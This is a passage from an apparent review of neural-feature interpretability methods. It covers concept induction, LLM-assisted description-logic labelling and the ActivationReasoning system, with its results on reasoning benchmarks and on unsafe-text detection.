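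Concept induction is well suited to this test because it always looks for a difference between two sets. The texts that activate only the first feature could be the positives, and those that activate only the second could be the negatives. "Plural noun" would apply to both sets and score poorly, while "plural noun in a mathematical text" could separate them. With the usual negatives, which barely activate the unit, the broader label could still score well.

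### Language models as annotators and as search tools

A language model could do the tagging. It can use context to identify which kind of oil a sentence mentions, and it can tag grammar, tone and topic in one pass. This would remove the largest part of the work, and people could still inspect the search. But an error in the tags could produce a wrong label with a perfect score, and people could check only a small sample of 50 million snippets. The errors may also be systematic. If the tagging model fails to detect sarcasm in the same places as the model under study, the tags will hide the cases that researchers need to see.

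Barua's 2024 doctoral proposal uses the language model in place of the reasoner. The first step was the GPT-4 work on photographs, in which people preferred GPT-4's descriptions to ECII's. The next is to fine-tune an open model to imitate a symbolic reasoner's output, so that it produces complex class expressions that can be verified with description logic. Barua and Hitzler (2025), in *Description Logic Concept Learning using Large Language Models*, achieved part of this without fine-tuning, by translating the examples and background knowledge into ordinary language and having pretrained models write class expressions.

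Using a language model to propose labels and a reasoner to check them looks more promising than full replacement or automatic tagging alone. Search is slow because the program has to test thousands of candidates, but even a slow reasoner such as Pellet, at its average speed on the chemical data, could check five suggestions in less than a minute. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the check gives it a low score. However, the result is only as reliable as the tags, and the reasoner can check only proposals that use classes in the ontology.

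### Logical rules over named features

ActivationReasoning, the system that Helff and colleagues built, uses logic after the features have names. It works in three stages:

1. For each concept, such as "bridge", people supply text in which every relevant token has a label. The system finds the sparse features whose average values differ most between "bridge" tokens and the rest, and sets a threshold for when the concept counts as present.
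2. As the language model reads new text, the system records which concepts are active.
3. A program applies rules written by the user, such as "bridge and San Francisco and USA imply Golden Gate Bridge", until no new conclusions follow. The system can then push the model's activations towards those conclusions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three reasoning tests. In PrOntoQA and ProverQA, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In Rail2Country, the task is to match the colours of a train's cars to a country's flag, and the harder version replaces "red" with phrases such as "coloured like a tomato".

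| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with ActivationReasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, comparisons | 29.7 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 46.4 |

The gains are large, but the comparison is uneven because Helff and colleagues encoded each problem's rules for the logic program, while the other models had to read the rules as text and reason through them. A program that applies rules mechanically is no more likely to make a mistake after five steps than after one. The results mainly show that the system can recognise the concepts in a model's activations well enough for the rules to work. The Rail2Country comparisons are a harder test of this recognition, and the system reached 86.0 percent in them with Gemma 2 9B,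 another small model.

A fourth test used 14 categories of unsafe text. The baseline, which used the most strongly activating sparse feature for each category, had an average balanced accuracy of 57.9 percent, where chance is 50 percent. ActivationReasoning reached 73.4 percent with one feature per category and 83.0 percent with small decision trees that combined several features. For terrorism, the single feature scored 52.2 percent and the decision tree scored 86.0 percent. Some abstract categories evidently do not correspond to single features, so a method that gives each feature one name would miss them.

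ActivationReasoning and concept induction work in opposite directions. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of bridges. Concept induction would start from the feature, collect the texts that activate it and return "bridge" as its name. ActivationReasoning starts from the word "bridge" and the labelled tokens and returns the feature. It finds that feature only if someone thinks to look for bridges, a limit it shares with the method of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite. ActivationReasoning's rules then deduce consequences from names people have already chosen. Helff and colleagues describe the current version as purely deductive and suggest adding programs that learn rules from examples.

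Concept induction could fill that gap by using the named features as its vocabulary. Given texts that people had marked as safe or unsafe, it could search for a combination of features that separates the two groups and propose it as a rule. The rule would be reliable only if features keep their meaning when combined, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) casts doubt on this. The researchers took the tokens that activate both of two sparse features, wrote a rule to describe them, and looked for the part of the feature dictionary that best matches everything the rule covers. For 24 of 37 pairs, the best match was a third, much larger feature. A language model compared the meanings in 23 of these cases and judged them unrelated in 12. In one case, the shared tokens were farming terms, but the matching feature was for everyday nouns in German,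 French, Spanish and Portuguese.
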